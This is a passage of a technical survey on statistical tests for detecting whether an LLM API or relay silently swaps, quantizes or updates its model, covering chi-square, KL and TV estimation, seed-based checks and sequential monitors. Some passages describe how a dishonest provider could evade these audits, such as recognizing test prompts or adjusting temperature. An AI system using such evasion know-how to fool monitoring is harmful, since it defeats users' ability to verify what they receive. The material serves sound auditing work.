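Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, audit relays, which are resellers that forward requests to other companies' models. They reduce the output further by using five prompts to make the model pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colors. Models differ in which options they tend to pick. The tester stores 1,000 reference answers per prompt and collects 50 new ones. Pearson's chi-square test compares the new answers with the reference answers on each prompt, using the pooled frequencies as the expected ones.

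The Cauchy combination test merges the five p-values into one:

T = (1/5) Σ tan(π(½ − p_j)), with combined p-value ½ − arctan(T)/π.

A very small p_j makes its tangent very large, so a single revealing prompt can decide the result. If one p-value is 0.0001 and the other four are 0.5, the combined value is 0.0005. The published algorithm sets p_j to 1 when both endpoints always give the same answer, which sends the tangent to minus infinity and overrides the evidence from all other prompts. An implementation has to drop such prompts or cap their p-values below 1.

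Rare answers are again a problem for Pearson's statistic. An answer that never occurs among the 1,000 reference answers but occurs once among the 50 new ones adds 20 to the statistic, enough to exceed the 5% threshold, which is about 17 with ten possible answers. Malformed answers, which have their own category, could easily cause this. It can't have happened often in the experiments, since the combined p-values for unchanged models averaged between 0.5 and 0.6.

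Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ordered pairs of 16 recent models. For most substitutions, the average combined p-value was between 0.001 and 0.0001. They treat any p_j below 0.0001 as 0.0001, so these averages are close to the smallest possible value and don't indicate how far apart two models are. For four claimed models they examined in detail, at least 99.5% of decisions were correct, and each audit cost $0.003 to $0.048. But only one in sixteen of those decisions concerned an unchanged model, so even a false-alarm rate of 8% would be compatible with 99.5% accuracy.

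The test can detect only changes that affect the answers to these five prompts. As with the other text tests, different settings can trigger an alarm even when the model is the same. A dishonest relay could also learn to recognize the prompts, answer them with the advertised model and send all other requests to a cheaper one. Zhu and colleagues try to make this harder by sending each prompt to the service only once and taking their prompts from ordinary conversations.

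## What do log probabilities add?

With log probabilities, a tester can compute the likelihood ratio of a whole response after seeing it only once. Averages of these ratios estimate the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence or the total variation distance (TV) between distributions over whole responses.

### Adding up the divergence of each token

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log likelihood ratio is a sum with one term per token. Averaging this sum under P gives the chain rule:

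KL(P‖Q) = Σ_t E[KL(P_t‖Q_t)]

Here P_t and Q_t are the two distributions for token t given the text before it, and the average is over texts drawn from P. The rule for independent outputs, KL(P^n‖Q^n) = n KL(P‖Q), is the special case in which earlier tokens don't affect later ones.

If the average KL divergence is 0.001 per token, it adds up to 0.5 over 500 tokens, and Pinsker's inequality then limits the TV between whole responses to √(0.5/2) = 0.5. Applying the inequality to each token and adding up the limits gives 500 × 0.022 = 11, which is useless because TV never exceeds 1. If the differences at separate tokens are small and independent, the log likelihood ratio is roughly normal with variance 1, and the actual TV is about 0.38.

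Price and colleagues attribute KL's popularity largely to this rule, because comparing log probabilities one step at a time gives an unbiased estimate of KL for the whole response. KL also suits language model training, since the usual training loss equals the KL divergence from the data to the model plus a constant, and it is smooth enough for gradient methods. TV has no chain rule, so its values at each token don't determine its value for the whole response. If TV is 0.01 at each of 500 tokens, TV between whole responses is 0.99 when each change moves 1% of the probability to a token the old model never produced, but only 0.18 when each change shifts an even split between two tokens from 50% to 51%.

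The chain rule also means that a single token can make the whole sum infinite. This happens if Q cuts off a token that P keeps, even after only one possible beginning of a response. Qwen's developers, for example, recommend keeping only the top 20 tokens out of a vocabulary of 151,643. With such a cutoff, P and Q can keep different tokens even when the model hasn't changed. Price and colleagues sent the same text to the same model up to 64 times and collected every token that appeared in the top 20. The total exceeded 20 by 3–5% for ordinary models and by about 10% for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of its network.

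### Estimating KL with less noise

When KL is finite, the simplest way to estimate it is to draw M responses from P and average their log likelihood ratios, log(P(x)/Q(x)). *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) points out that this estimate is correct on average but varies a lot, and can even be negative. In the 500-token example, the log ratio has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. An estimate from one response is negative 31% of the time, and an average over ten responses is negative 6% of the time.

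A common remedy is to add a control variate, a term whose average is known to be zero. The usual choice is r − 1, where r = Q(x)/P(x). Since log r is never above r − 1, adding this term makes every response's contribution non-negative, but it can either lower or raise the variance. In the 500-token example, the variance falls from 1 to 0.72. At 2,000 tokens and the same KL per token, it rises from 4 to about 50, because a few responses have enormous values of r. Multiplying the added term by a well-chosen constant avoids this increase, but at 2,000 tokens the best constant lowers the variance only to 3.7.

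Amini and colleagues use the chain rule instead. They still draw responses from P, but at each position they replace the sampled token's log ratio with the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. This technique, called Rao-Blackwellization, takes no extra model runs because a model computes the probabilities of all tokens before it picks one. The estimate is still correct on average and is never negative. Its variance is never higher than that of the simple estimate, because it removes the randomness in which token comes next and leaves only the randomness in the text before it. If every next-token divergence were exactly 0.001, one 500-token response would give an estimate of exactly 0.5.

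Amini and colleagues compared estimators on GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning it toward positive film reviews, and this one gave the most stable results. It needs the probability of every token that P can produce, which most commercial services don't return. It also assumes a finite KL divergence, so it can't handle tokens that only P can produce.

### Estimating TV from likelihood ratios

TV is the sum of all the positive differences P(x) − Q(x). Writing each one as P(x) times 1 − Q(x)/P(x) turns the sum into an average under P:

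TV(P, Q) = E[max(1 − Q(x)/P(x), 0)]

Price and colleagues base their estimator on this formula, which they adapt from earlier work on distribution testing. The tester draws N responses from P, computes each one's probability under both models, and averages the scores max(1 − Q(x)/P(x), 0). For the refund chatbot, which moved from (0.70, 0.29, 0.01) to (0.68, 0.29, 0.03), "Yes" scores 0.0286 and the other two answers score zero. "Yes" makes up 70% of answers under P, so the average is 0.02, which is the correct distance.

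Every score lies between 0 and 1. A response that Q cannot produce scores exactly 1, whereas it would make a KL estimate infinite. For averages of independent values between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error of ε or more to 2e^(−2Nε²). To be within ε with probability 1 − δ, a tester therefore needs

N = log(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Keeping the error to at most 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 responses, and keeping it to at most 0.05 takes 738. Neither number depends on response length or vocabulary size.

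Length does affect the number of queries each response needs. If a query returns the log probabilities of one next token, a response of n tokens takes n queries to generate and n more to score under each model. For 500 tokens and an error ε of 0.01, the total is about 28 million queries. Price and colleagues prove that any method needs at least on the order of n/ε² queries in the worst case. Their hard case divides responses into many groups. In each group, the two models are either identical or differ only at the final token, and finding that token takes about n queries. Checking one group gives as much information as one toss of a coin whose bias equals the distance, and estimating that bias to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses.

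### Noisy log probabilities and no log probabilities

Real services return slightly different log probabilities for identical requests. Price and colleagues model this by assuming that the returned probabilities are correct on average and have relative variance σ². Sample access is the extreme case, where a single random token serves as an estimate that gives that token probability 1 and all others 0. This estimate is also correct on average, and its relative variance is one less than the number of possible tokens.

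The table gives their bounds on the number of queries, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. K is the largest number of tokens that can come next at any position. The last column evaluates the bounds in the middle column at n = 500, K = 20, ε = 0.1 and, for the noisy case, σ = 0.019.

| What a query returns | No method can use fewer than | Their method uses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact log probabilities | n/ε² | n/ε² | 50,000 |
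| Noisy log probabilities | (n + nσ²)/ε² | (n + n²σ²)/ε² | 59,000 |
| One random next token | nK/ε² | n²K/ε² | 500 million |

The best earlier bound for sample access was of order n³/ε⁵ times the full vocabulary size, or about 2 × 10^18 for Qwen's vocabulary. No one has yet shown whether the remaining gap of a factor n between the two columns can be closed.

For noisy probabilities, Price and colleagues use a different score. They draw each response from P or Q with equal probability and average |P(x) − Q(x)| / (P(x) + Q(x)). With exact probabilities, the expected value of this score is also TV. But the score ignores the sign of a difference, so random errors do not cancel across responses. Suppose two copies of one model return token probabilities with independent relative errors of 1.9%. Over 500 tokens, the errors give the log likelihood ratio a standard deviation of about 0.6, although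 its true value is zero. These errors count as distance whichever copy they favor, so the estimated TV is about 0.23 when the true TV is zero. Collecting more responses does not reduce this bias.

Scoring the same response repeatedly helps because the errors partly cancel before the tester compares the two probabilities. With r repeats, the relative variance of each token probability falls to σ²/r, and that of the whole response to about nσ²/r. In the example, the noise floor drops to 0.06 with 16 repeats and 0.02 with 100. A real difference does not shrink with more repeats. Price and colleagues compared several programs for computing attention, the operation through which a model relates tokens to each other. The distance between the cuDNN library and the software's automatic setting, which was also using cuDNN, kept falling until it reached the noise floor. The distance between two other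 programs settled at a positive value.

Scoring the same response repeatedly helps only if the errors are independent, and a server that handles requests together can give consecutive repeats similar errors. Price and colleagues measured correlations of up to 0.08 and judged them small enough to ignore in their setup. To save queries, they score most responses a few times and a small number many times, then use the small group to correct the rest. On real engines, this reduced the queries needed for the same accuracy by a factor of about 1.3 at best, compared with the best fixed number of repeats.

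Sample access also needed far more queries in practice. On an artificial problem with a known answer, it took about 600 times as many as exact log probabilities to reach a typical error of 0.05. In real 500-token responses, the least probable token typically had a probability of about 0.0008, so a tester who only draws samples needs more than a thousand draws at that position to expect to see it once.

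### One pair of engines, many distances

Price and colleagues compared vLLM and SGLang running identical weights. Each program generated 512 responses of 500 tokens to the prompt "Tell me a story about a robot learning to paint," sampling from the top 20 tokens. The estimated TV was 0.586, which means that a tester who knows both distributions can correctly identify which program generated a single story 79% of the time.

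Very small differences between the two programs add up to this distance. About one token in 1,500 had a probability of zero under one of the programs. Such tokens appeared in 29% of responses, and each of those responses scores 1, so together they contribute 0.29 to the total distance. For the other tokens, the log probabilities under the two programs differed with a standard deviation of only 0.051. If these differences were independent, they would put the responses with no zero-probability token about 0.43 apart. Those are 71% of all responses, so they would add 0.31, close to the 0.30 that Price and colleagues measured.

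The distance also changed with the conditions of the measurement.

| Change from the main measurement | Estimated TV |
|---|---|
| None | 0.586 |
| Coding prompt instead of a story | 0.37 |
| Top 5 tokens kept | 0.86 |
| Top 100 tokens kept | 0.45 |
| Same responses, scored in batches of 256 | 0.363 |
| Same responses, scored in batches of 1,024 | 0.423 |
| Same responses, scored with the programs' own scoring functions | 0.550 |
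| New run set up for 2,000 tokens, first 500 compared | 0.541 |

The coding prompt gave a smaller distance than the story, probably because the model was more certain of its next token. The tokens it picked had an average probability of 0.70 for the code and 0.54 for the story, and the two programs agreed more closely on probable tokens. Keeping the top 100 tokens instead of the top 5 reduced the part of the distance due to support mismatch from 0.73 to 0.06, but increased the part due to different probabilities from 0.13 to 0.39. The total was still falling at 100, so these measurements don't establish the distance without a cutoff.

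In the main measurement, the server processed requests in batches of 512. Price and colleagues attribute the drop to 0.363 and 0.423 to the new batch sizes alone. However, they state in their appendix that these two values come from scoring with the top 100 tokens, so part of the drop may come from the looser cutoff. The difference between 0.363 and 0.423 doesn't have this problem, because both values use the same cutoff. Neither value is the distance between two services running at the new batch size, because the responses still came from the original batches.

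The scoring method can also be wrong. Both programs have a function that scores a finished text, but it computes probabilities differently from the way the program does when generating text. SGLang's function gave a probability of zero to 37% of SGLang's own responses. Price and colleagues instead made each program generate the response again, forcing every token and recording the probability it would have had. With this method, no program gave zero probability to its own output in the main measurement. In the run set up for 2,000 tokens, memory limits made SGLang's batches differ between generation and scoring, and 19% of its responses received zero probability within the first 500 tokens. A tester can check any service that scores text by having it score its own output and looking for zero probabilities.

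The TV of 0.586 therefore holds only for these two programs with this prompt, length, cutoff and batch size. An alarm with a TV threshold of 0.5 would flag the story but not the code. To detect a change over time, a tester has to keep these conditions fixed and compare each new distance with the distance between the reference and itself.

### When TV is close to 1

As responses get longer, TV approaches 1 and no longer shows which of two changes is larger. Suppose one update has a KL divergence of 0.05 per token and another has 0.1. Over 500 tokens, their KL divergences are 25 and 50, but both have a TV above 0.999, assuming small and independent differences. A TV estimate with an error of 0.01 can't distinguish them. A developer choosing between two compressed versions of a model would therefore need KL to get a useful ranking.

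Comparing only the first 20 tokens of each response also helps, giving TVs of about 0.52 and 0.68 for the same two updates. But this misses changes that appear only later, while KL can cover the full response if the two models can produce the same tokens.

### Comparing average log probabilities

A tester who only wants to know whether something changed doesn't need to estimate a divergence. The log-probability tracking method of Chauvin and colleagues sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most probable tokens. The token itself doesn't matter. The tester repeats the request, averages the log probability of each listed token, and compares the averages from two periods:

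S = (1/m) Σ |a_i − b_i|

Here a_i and b_i are the old and new averages for token i, and m is the number of different tokens across all replies. If a token is missing from one reply, the method gives it the lowest log probability in that reply, since its true value can't be higher. Shuffling the replies between the two periods then shows how large S gets when nothing has changed.

S gives every listed token the same weight, however rare it is. For the refund chatbot, the log probability of "Maybe" rises by 1.10 and that of "Yes" falls by 0.03, so S is 0.38. If "No" gains the 0.02 of probability instead, S is only 0.03. Like chi-square, S is much more sensitive to changes in rare outputs than in common ones. S also doesn't measure how much the log probabilities fluctuate around their averages, so if they became noisier but kept the same averages, S would stay the same apart from sampling error.

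Chauvin and colleagues tested this method on TinyChange, their benchmark of small changes. For this test, it consisted of 58 altered versions of each of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each version was fine-tuned for up to 512 steps, had at least 0.1% of its weights removed, or had random noise added. Some of the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the full model. The training examples were real conversations with GPT-4, chosen because they resemble what the models already produce, so fine-tuning on them should be hard to detect.

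They compared log-probability tracking with Model Equality Testing and with accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. Each test used ten replies per prompt from each version. The costs are for GPT-4.1.

| Method | Area under the ROC curve | Share of weights removed before the area reaches 0.9 | Yearly cost, one reply per prompt every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.1% or less | $0.14 |
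| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 6% | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 50% | $146 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the first two areas overlap (0.864–0.958 and 0.802–0.944), so the clearest advantages of log-probability tracking are its low cost and its sensitivity to small changes. The yearly costs cover one reply per prompt each hour, not a full test. Ten new replies every hour would still cost only about $1.42 a year with log-probability tracking. Longer prompts barely helped. The longest of the 16 prompts, at 33 tokens, had an area only about 0.01 larger than the prompt "x".

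The method detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but all three methods had trouble with LoRA. In one small Qwen model, a LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step, and it took 256 LoRA steps to move them as far as one ordinary step. A provider's update could go unnoticed if it used a short LoRA run.

The live study that flagged 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints used a much stricter rule than the benchmark. It compared neighboring windows of 24 hourly replies and required S to be above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the listed tokens' probabilities have changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. This rule would not have flagged the refund chatbot's change, which had an S of 0.38, so the study probably missed many small updates. One flagged change, at the provider Chutes, seems to have been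 superficial, since the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not.

The method also depends on what providers allow. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on the gateway OpenRouter, though not on its own API. At the same token prices, this makes each reply about 12 times as expensive. A provider could also recognize the letter "x" as a test and return stored values.

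### Fixing the random seed

Log probabilities can be useful even when the service returns only text, if the tester can run the reference model. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, combine them with the random seed, the number from which the serving software generates its random choices. Many serving programs pick a token by adding a random number g_i to each token's score and taking the highest total. With temperature T and logits z_i, the token is the one with the largest

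z_i + T g_i.

If the g_i are drawn from the standard Gumbel distribution, this rule selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. A tester who knows the seed can reproduce every g_i, then run the reference model on the service's response and work out which token that model would have picked at each position.

Two unchanged copies of the refund chatbot give the same answer 57% of the time when their seeds differ. With the same seed and no numerical noise, they always agree, so a single disagreement proves that the chatbot has changed. The old and new chatbots disagree on 2.6% of seeds, which gives a tester a 95% chance of seeing a disagreement within 116 answers. The earlier test, which compared counts of "Maybe", used 530 answers.

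The gain is far greater for the even split. When "Yes" moves from 50% to 51%, the old and new models disagree on 1% of seeds. The tester therefore needs 299 answers, the same number as for a new token that appears 1% of the time, instead of 27,050. Numerical noise reduces this gain. If unchanged copies already disagree on 2% of tokens and the change raises that to 3%, a test that only counts disagreements needs about 2,600 tokens.

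Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched between correctly configured systems. To separate harmless disagreements from real ones, their Token-DiFR score measures how large each disagreement is:

score = max_i (z_i + T g_i) − (z_c + T g_c),

where c is the token that the service returned. The score is zero if the tester's model would have picked the same token. It is small if two tokens were nearly tied, as usually happens with rounding errors, and large if the service's token was far behind. Karvonen and colleagues cap very large scores and average them over many tokens.

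The Token-DiFR experiments covered three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and measured detection at false-alarm rates of about 1%. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens, with an area under the ROC curve above 0.999. Detecting 8-bit storage of the model's working memory of earlier tokens was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On the 30-billion-parameter model, the average score failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the tester had to accept several kinds of hardware as normal. It did detect the change when the tester and the service used the same hardware and software.

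Without the seed, the tester can still compute the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log probability of the returned tokens under the reference model. Karvonen and colleagues found that detecting changes such as quantization this way takes roughly 5 to 10 times as many samples as testing with the seed. A provider that serves a 4-bit model can also easily cheat this test by adjusting the temperature until the average matches the original model's, which reduces detection almost to chance. Token-DiFR still detected the quantized model, because adjusting the temperature doesn't restore the individual tokens that the seed determines.

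If the provider cooperates further, it can send a compressed copy of the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to the logits. Karvonen and colleagues' Activation-DiFR compares these with the tester's own and detects 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from two tokens. But it only confirms that the right model processed the text, so a provider could generate the text with some other method and run the right model on it afterward.

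Both versions of DiFR require the model's weights, so customers can't use them on closed models, though the developers can. Token-DiFR also requires a provider that accepts a seed and discloses how it samples. At temperature zero, the term T g_i disappears and no seed is needed, so anyone with the weights can already check services that offer open models. A dishonest provider could pass this check by running the advertised model only for requests at temperature zero.

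## Which divergence matters when monitoring runs continuously?

A batch test collects its outputs, produces a result and ends. A monitor keeps sampling, so testers judge it by how quickly it detects a change and how long it runs between false alarms. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the changed distribution first, relates these two times.

### Repeated looks at an unchanged service

An hourly test at the 5% significance level, run each time on fresh outputs, raises an average of 1.2 false alarms a day on an unchanged service, and at least one on 71% of days. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5% would require running each of the 8,760 tests at a significance level of about one in 175,000.

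False alarms still accumulate if the tester adds each hour's outputs to one growing batch, but more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data. For a two-sided normal test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five equally spaced looks and 25% after twenty. Wolpert uses the law of the iterated logarithm to show that the p-value for an unchanged service eventually falls below any level the tester picks.

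The likelihood ratio works better for continuous monitoring. Each new output x multiplies it by Q(x)/P(x), and if nothing has changed, that factor averages Σ P(x) × Q(x)/P(x) = 1. If the tester stops as soon as the ratio reaches 20, the ratio's expected value at that point is still at most 1, so the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. The tester can therefore check after every output indefinitely, with a total false-alarm probability of at most 5%.

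### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (1945) uses this property to stop early. After each output, the tester adds log(Q(x)/P(x)) to a running sum and follows three rules:

- If the sum reaches log((1 − β)/α), declare a change.
- If it falls to log(β/(1 − α)), declare no change.
- Otherwise, take another output.

With both error rates at 5%, the limits are 2.94 and −2.94. For the shift from an even split to 51% "Yes", each "Yes" adds 0.0198 and each "No" subtracts 0.0202.

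The expected sum at stopping equals the average amount each output adds times the expected number of outputs. After a change, the sum ends near 2.94 in 95% of runs and near −2.94 in the other 5%, which averages 2.65. Each output adds KL(Q‖P) = 0.0002 on average, so the test takes about 2.65 / 0.0002 = 13,250 outputs on average. The KL inequality gave this same number earlier as the minimum for a fixed-size test, but that test actually needs 27,050.

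Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error probabilities has a smaller average sample size than the sequential probability ratio test, whether or not the change has happened (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*). The proof assumes independent outputs from a single distribution. The test saves outputs only on average, and some runs last longer than the fixed-size test. If the share of "Yes" has moved only to 50.5%, the sum of log-likelihood ratios drifts neither up nor down, and the test takes about 21,700 outputs on average.

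### Page's CUSUM

Wald's test assumes that every output comes from the same distribution. A monitored service may run for months before changing, and meanwhile the sum falls by KL(P‖Q) per output. After 100,000 unchanged outputs, the sum for the even split is about −20. If the change happens then, it takes another 100,000 outputs just to bring the sum back to zero.

E. S. Page's cumulative sum procedure (CUSUM), from 1954, prevents this by never letting the sum go below zero:

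W_n = max(W_(n−1) + log(Q(x_n)/P(x_n)), 0), starting from W_0 = 0.

The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. For the refund chatbot, a "Maybe" adds 1.10 to W, a "Yes" subtracts 0.029 and a "No" changes nothing. If W starts at 0, one "Maybe" raises it to 1.10, twenty "Yes" answers then lower it to 0.52, and a second "Maybe" raises it to 1.62. With 38 "Yes" answers between the two instead of twenty, W would have been back at zero before the second "Maybe".

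Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain the reset differently in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. A tester who doesn't know when the change happened could keep a separate sum for every possible starting date. W is the largest of these sums, so CUSUM in effect estimates the date of the change as it runs.

In one example, the mean of a normal variable moves from 0 to 0.1 standard deviations after 500 observations, a shift too small to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raises the alarm 60 observations after the shift. The average delay at this threshold is around 200 observations, so the short delay here was luck. With a threshold of 1, the same data would have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

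### Lorden's bound on the delay

Let γ be the average number of outputs before a false alarm when nothing changes. Gary Lorden measured delay by its worst case, which is the expected number of outputs from the change to the alarm, for the least favorable date of change and the least favorable outputs before it. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that arrives when W is zero. Lorden proved in 1971 that for large γ the smallest possible worst-case delay is approximately

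log γ / KL(Q‖P),

and that CUSUM achieves it. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives the intuition. An alarm requires log γ units of evidence, and each output after the change supplies KL(Q‖P) units on average.

Lorden's proof that CUSUM is this fast starts from a one-sided version of Wald's test, which can only declare a change. If its threshold is log γ, this test has at most a 1/γ probability of ever raising a false alarm. The tester starts a new copy at every output and raises an alarm when any copy does. Bartroff and Tartakovsky state Lorden's theorem that the average time to a false alarm is then at least γ. This combined rule is CUSUM. After a change, it raises an alarm no later than the copy that started at the change, which takes about log γ / KL(Q‖P) outputs.

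The exponent in Stein's lemma is KL(P‖Q) because a miss occurs when outputs from Q look typical of P, so the log ratio is averaged under P. In continuous monitoring, the tester makes false alarms very rare and then waits for evidence of a change to build up. That evidence comes from outputs drawn from Q, so the log ratio is averaged under Q, which gives KL(Q‖P).

The table shows the worst-case delay when the monitor is allowed one false alarm per million outputs on average. At 1,000 outputs an hour, this is one false alarm about every six weeks. The last column gives the delay when the tester tunes CUSUM's threshold to give exactly that rate.

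| Change | KL(Q‖P) | Lorden's formula | CUSUM, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split (50% to 51%) | 0.0002 | 69,000 | about 21,700 |
| Token disappears (1% to 0) | 0.01005 | 1,375 | 917 |
| Two-way tie collapses to one token | 0.693 | 20 | 19 |
| Token appears (0 to 1%) | infinite | does not apply | 100 |

On a border input, a monitor can therefore detect a collapse after about 20 outputs. CUSUM counts how many times in a row the surviving token has appeared, and in a fair tie a run of 19 takes about a million outputs to occur by chance. A tester who doesn't know which token will survive can wait for a run of 20 of either one. KL(P‖Q) is infinite here, so using it instead of KL(Q‖P) would wrongly predict no delay.

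For the even split, the formula is more than three times too high. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) states that the time to a false alarm at threshold b grows in proportion to e^b. For this shift the constant of proportionality is about 5,000, because copies of the test that start a few outputs apart nearly always reach the same result and give few separate chances of a false alarm. A threshold of log 1,000,000, or 13.8, therefore gives one false alarm per five billion outputs, and a threshold of 5.33 is enough for one per million. Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM with its threshold tuned this way is exactly optimal for Lorden's criterion, so 21,700 is the real minimum.

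Tuning the monitor requires simulating it on the reference distribution. Its gain over a simpler scheme is modest. Testing separate batches of 15,000 outputs at a 1.5% significance level gives the same false alarm rate and takes about 28,000 outputs on average to detect a change that arrives mid-batch.

### When the reference sample missed a token

All of this assumes that the tester knows P. Suppose instead that the tester estimates P from 5,000 recorded outputs, and that the service has always produced a certain token once in 10,000 outputs. The recording has a 61% chance of missing the token, in which case the token's estimated probability is zero. If the assumed Q gives the token any probability, the token's log ratio is infinite, and a single harmless appearance raises the alarm. A monitor designed for one false alarm per million outputs would then raise one per 10,000.

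The problem gets worse when there are many rare tokens. By the standard Good-Turing estimate, the total probability of unseen tokens is about equal to the share of reference outputs whose token occurred only once. If 20 of 10,000 reference outputs had such a token, unseen tokens would make up about 0.2% of the service's output, and the monitor would raise a false alarm about once every 500 outputs.

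Smoothing replaces the zero with a small floor. A token absent from n outputs has a probability of at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence, so 30,000 reference outputs justify a floor of 0.0001. The floor protects the false-alarm rate but delays real alarms. When a new token starts to appear in 1% of outputs, each appearance multiplies the likelihood ratio by 100 and adds 4.6 to W. With a threshold of 13.8, the monitor needs at least four appearances, which takes somewhat over 400 outputs on average. A tester who knew the token was new would need only 100 on average.

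Capping the likelihood ratio works almost the same way. With a cap of 20, an appearance adds at most 3.0 to W, and detecting the same change takes roughly 700 outputs. In return, the false-alarm guarantee holds even if the missed token's true probability was as high as 0.05%, because the capped ratio still averages at most 1 under P. Establishing a bound of 0.05% takes only 6,000 reference outputs. A larger recording establishes a lower bound, which lets the tester use a higher cap and detect new tokens sooner.

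Errors in the reference probabilities of common tokens also matter when the change is small. *Dual Representation of Minimum Divergence Under Integral Constraints* (2026) considers a tester who knows only that the reference distribution belongs to some class. Lorden's formula then uses the smallest KL(Q‖P′) over all P′ in the class instead of KL(Q‖P). Suppose the tester knows only that the old share of "Yes" was within half a percentage point of 50%. If the share is now 51%, it may have moved from 50.5%. The divergence from 50.5% is a quarter of the divergence from 50%, so the formula's delay rises from 69,000 to 276,000 outputs. Estimating the old share to within half a point takes about 38,400 reference outputs.

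### Betting when the new distribution is unknown

CUSUM requires both P and Q. Testing by betting replaces the assumed Q with a strategy that can learn. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes part of it on each new output. Wealth must never become negative, and the payoffs must be fair under the null hypothesis, so that wealth can't be expected to grow if nothing has changed. In that case, Ville's inequality limits the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α to α, by the same argument as for the likelihood ratio. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) also uses e-processes, a more general kind of wealth that obeys the same inequality.

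When P is known, every such bet is a likelihood ratio in disguise. Suppose output x multiplies wealth by E(x), and the average of E under P is 1. Then R(x) = P(x)E(x) adds up to 1, so it is a probability distribution and E is R/P. If the outputs really come from Q, the logarithm of wealth grows on average by

Σ Q(x) log(R(x)/P(x)) = KL(Q‖P) − KL(Q‖R)

per output. The best bet is R = Q, which gives a growth rate of KL(Q‖P), and any other bet loses KL(Q‖R). For the even split, the best bet takes an average of about 15,000 outputs to reach a wealth of 20. A tester who bets on a shift to 50.5% still gets three quarters of the best growth rate. One who bets on 52% gets practically none, so it is safer to bet too little than too much.

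A tester can also estimate R from past outputs before each new bet. For yes/no answers, a common estimate of the probability of "Yes" is (number of "Yes" so far + ½)/(n + 1), where n is the number of outputs so far. The tester doesn't have to guess the size or direction of the change, but early bets are poor. In the even split, the expected log wealth reaches log 20 only after about 40,000 outputs.

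A wealth process has the same weakness as Wald's sum, because losses before the change delay the alarm after it. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), in which an auditor searches for subgroups where a model fails, adds a remedy based on the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure. In its classical form, that procedure puts one new unit of money into play before every output and adds up the results:

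T_n = (1 + T_(n−1)) × Q(x_n)/P(x_n).

If nothing has changed, the expected total after n outputs is exactly n, the amount put in. A false alarm at a total of one million therefore takes at least a million outputs on average.

This limits how often false alarms happen, but one will eventually occur. To keep the probability of any false alarm below 5% forever, the tester has to divide a single unit among all possible starting dates, as the 2026 paper's weighted sum does, which leaves tiny stakes for late dates. If the stake for date k is 1/(k(k + 1)), a bet on a change after a million outputs has to grow by a factor of about a trillion just to make up for its small stake. For the even split, detecting that change takes about 153,000 outputs even with the best bet.

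### The behavioral shift audit

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply betting to the case where the tester knows neither P nor Q. The tester sends each prompt to both the baseline model and the current one, and a scoring function gives each response a number between 0 and 1, such as its toxicity. If the scores are b and b′, wealth is multiplied by

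(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

Here φ is a small neural network. After every batch, the test retrains it on all earlier scores to make wealth grow as fast as possible. The test scores each batch before training the network on it, so the bets stay fair.

The values of φ must lie between −q and q for some q below ½, which keeps wealth positive. This also means no pair of responses can more than double wealth, so the restriction acts like a cap on the likelihood ratio. If a score that never occurred before starts to occur in 1% of responses, the test needs at least five occurrences to reach a wealth of 20, which takes about 500 pairs. Sampling the baseline as well as the current model also slows the test. For the even split, it halves the best growth rate to 0.0001, so the test takes about 30,000 pairs even with an ideal network.

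The tolerance ε lets small changes pass. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest difference in the average of φ that any allowed network can produce. This distance is related to the maximum mean discrepancy. If it is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1, so the 5% limit on false alarms holds.

Detection is less certain because wealth grows only if the average of log(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) exceeds ε. This is a stricter condition than the one in the paper, which claims that some bet makes money whenever the distance exceeds ε. In the even split, the distance is just under 0.01, but the best bet's average is 0.0001. With a tolerance of 0.005, wealth would shrink by about 0.5% per pair even with the best bet, and the test would almost certainly never detect the change.

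In the experiments, distances were estimated from geometric averages of the multipliers, which measure growth. This may explain why detection stopped close to the estimated distance.

The experiments on the strict version, with ε = 0, used Llama-3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, each fine-tuned on 50,000 unsafe responses to remove its safety training, with ten checkpoints saved per model. The models continued prompts from a toxicity dataset, and Google's Perspective API scored the continuations. The table gives the main results for Llama-3, all at α = 5%.

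| Comparison | Tolerance ε | Test runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, toxicity: checkpoints closest to the original | 0 | 48 each | almost 80% detected within 2,000 samples |
| 8B, toxicity: five versions tuned on unrelated tasks | 0.0038 | 24 each | all detected within 4,000 samples |
| 8B, translation: against Aya-23 8B | 0.0072 | 32 | nearly all detected after 100 samples |
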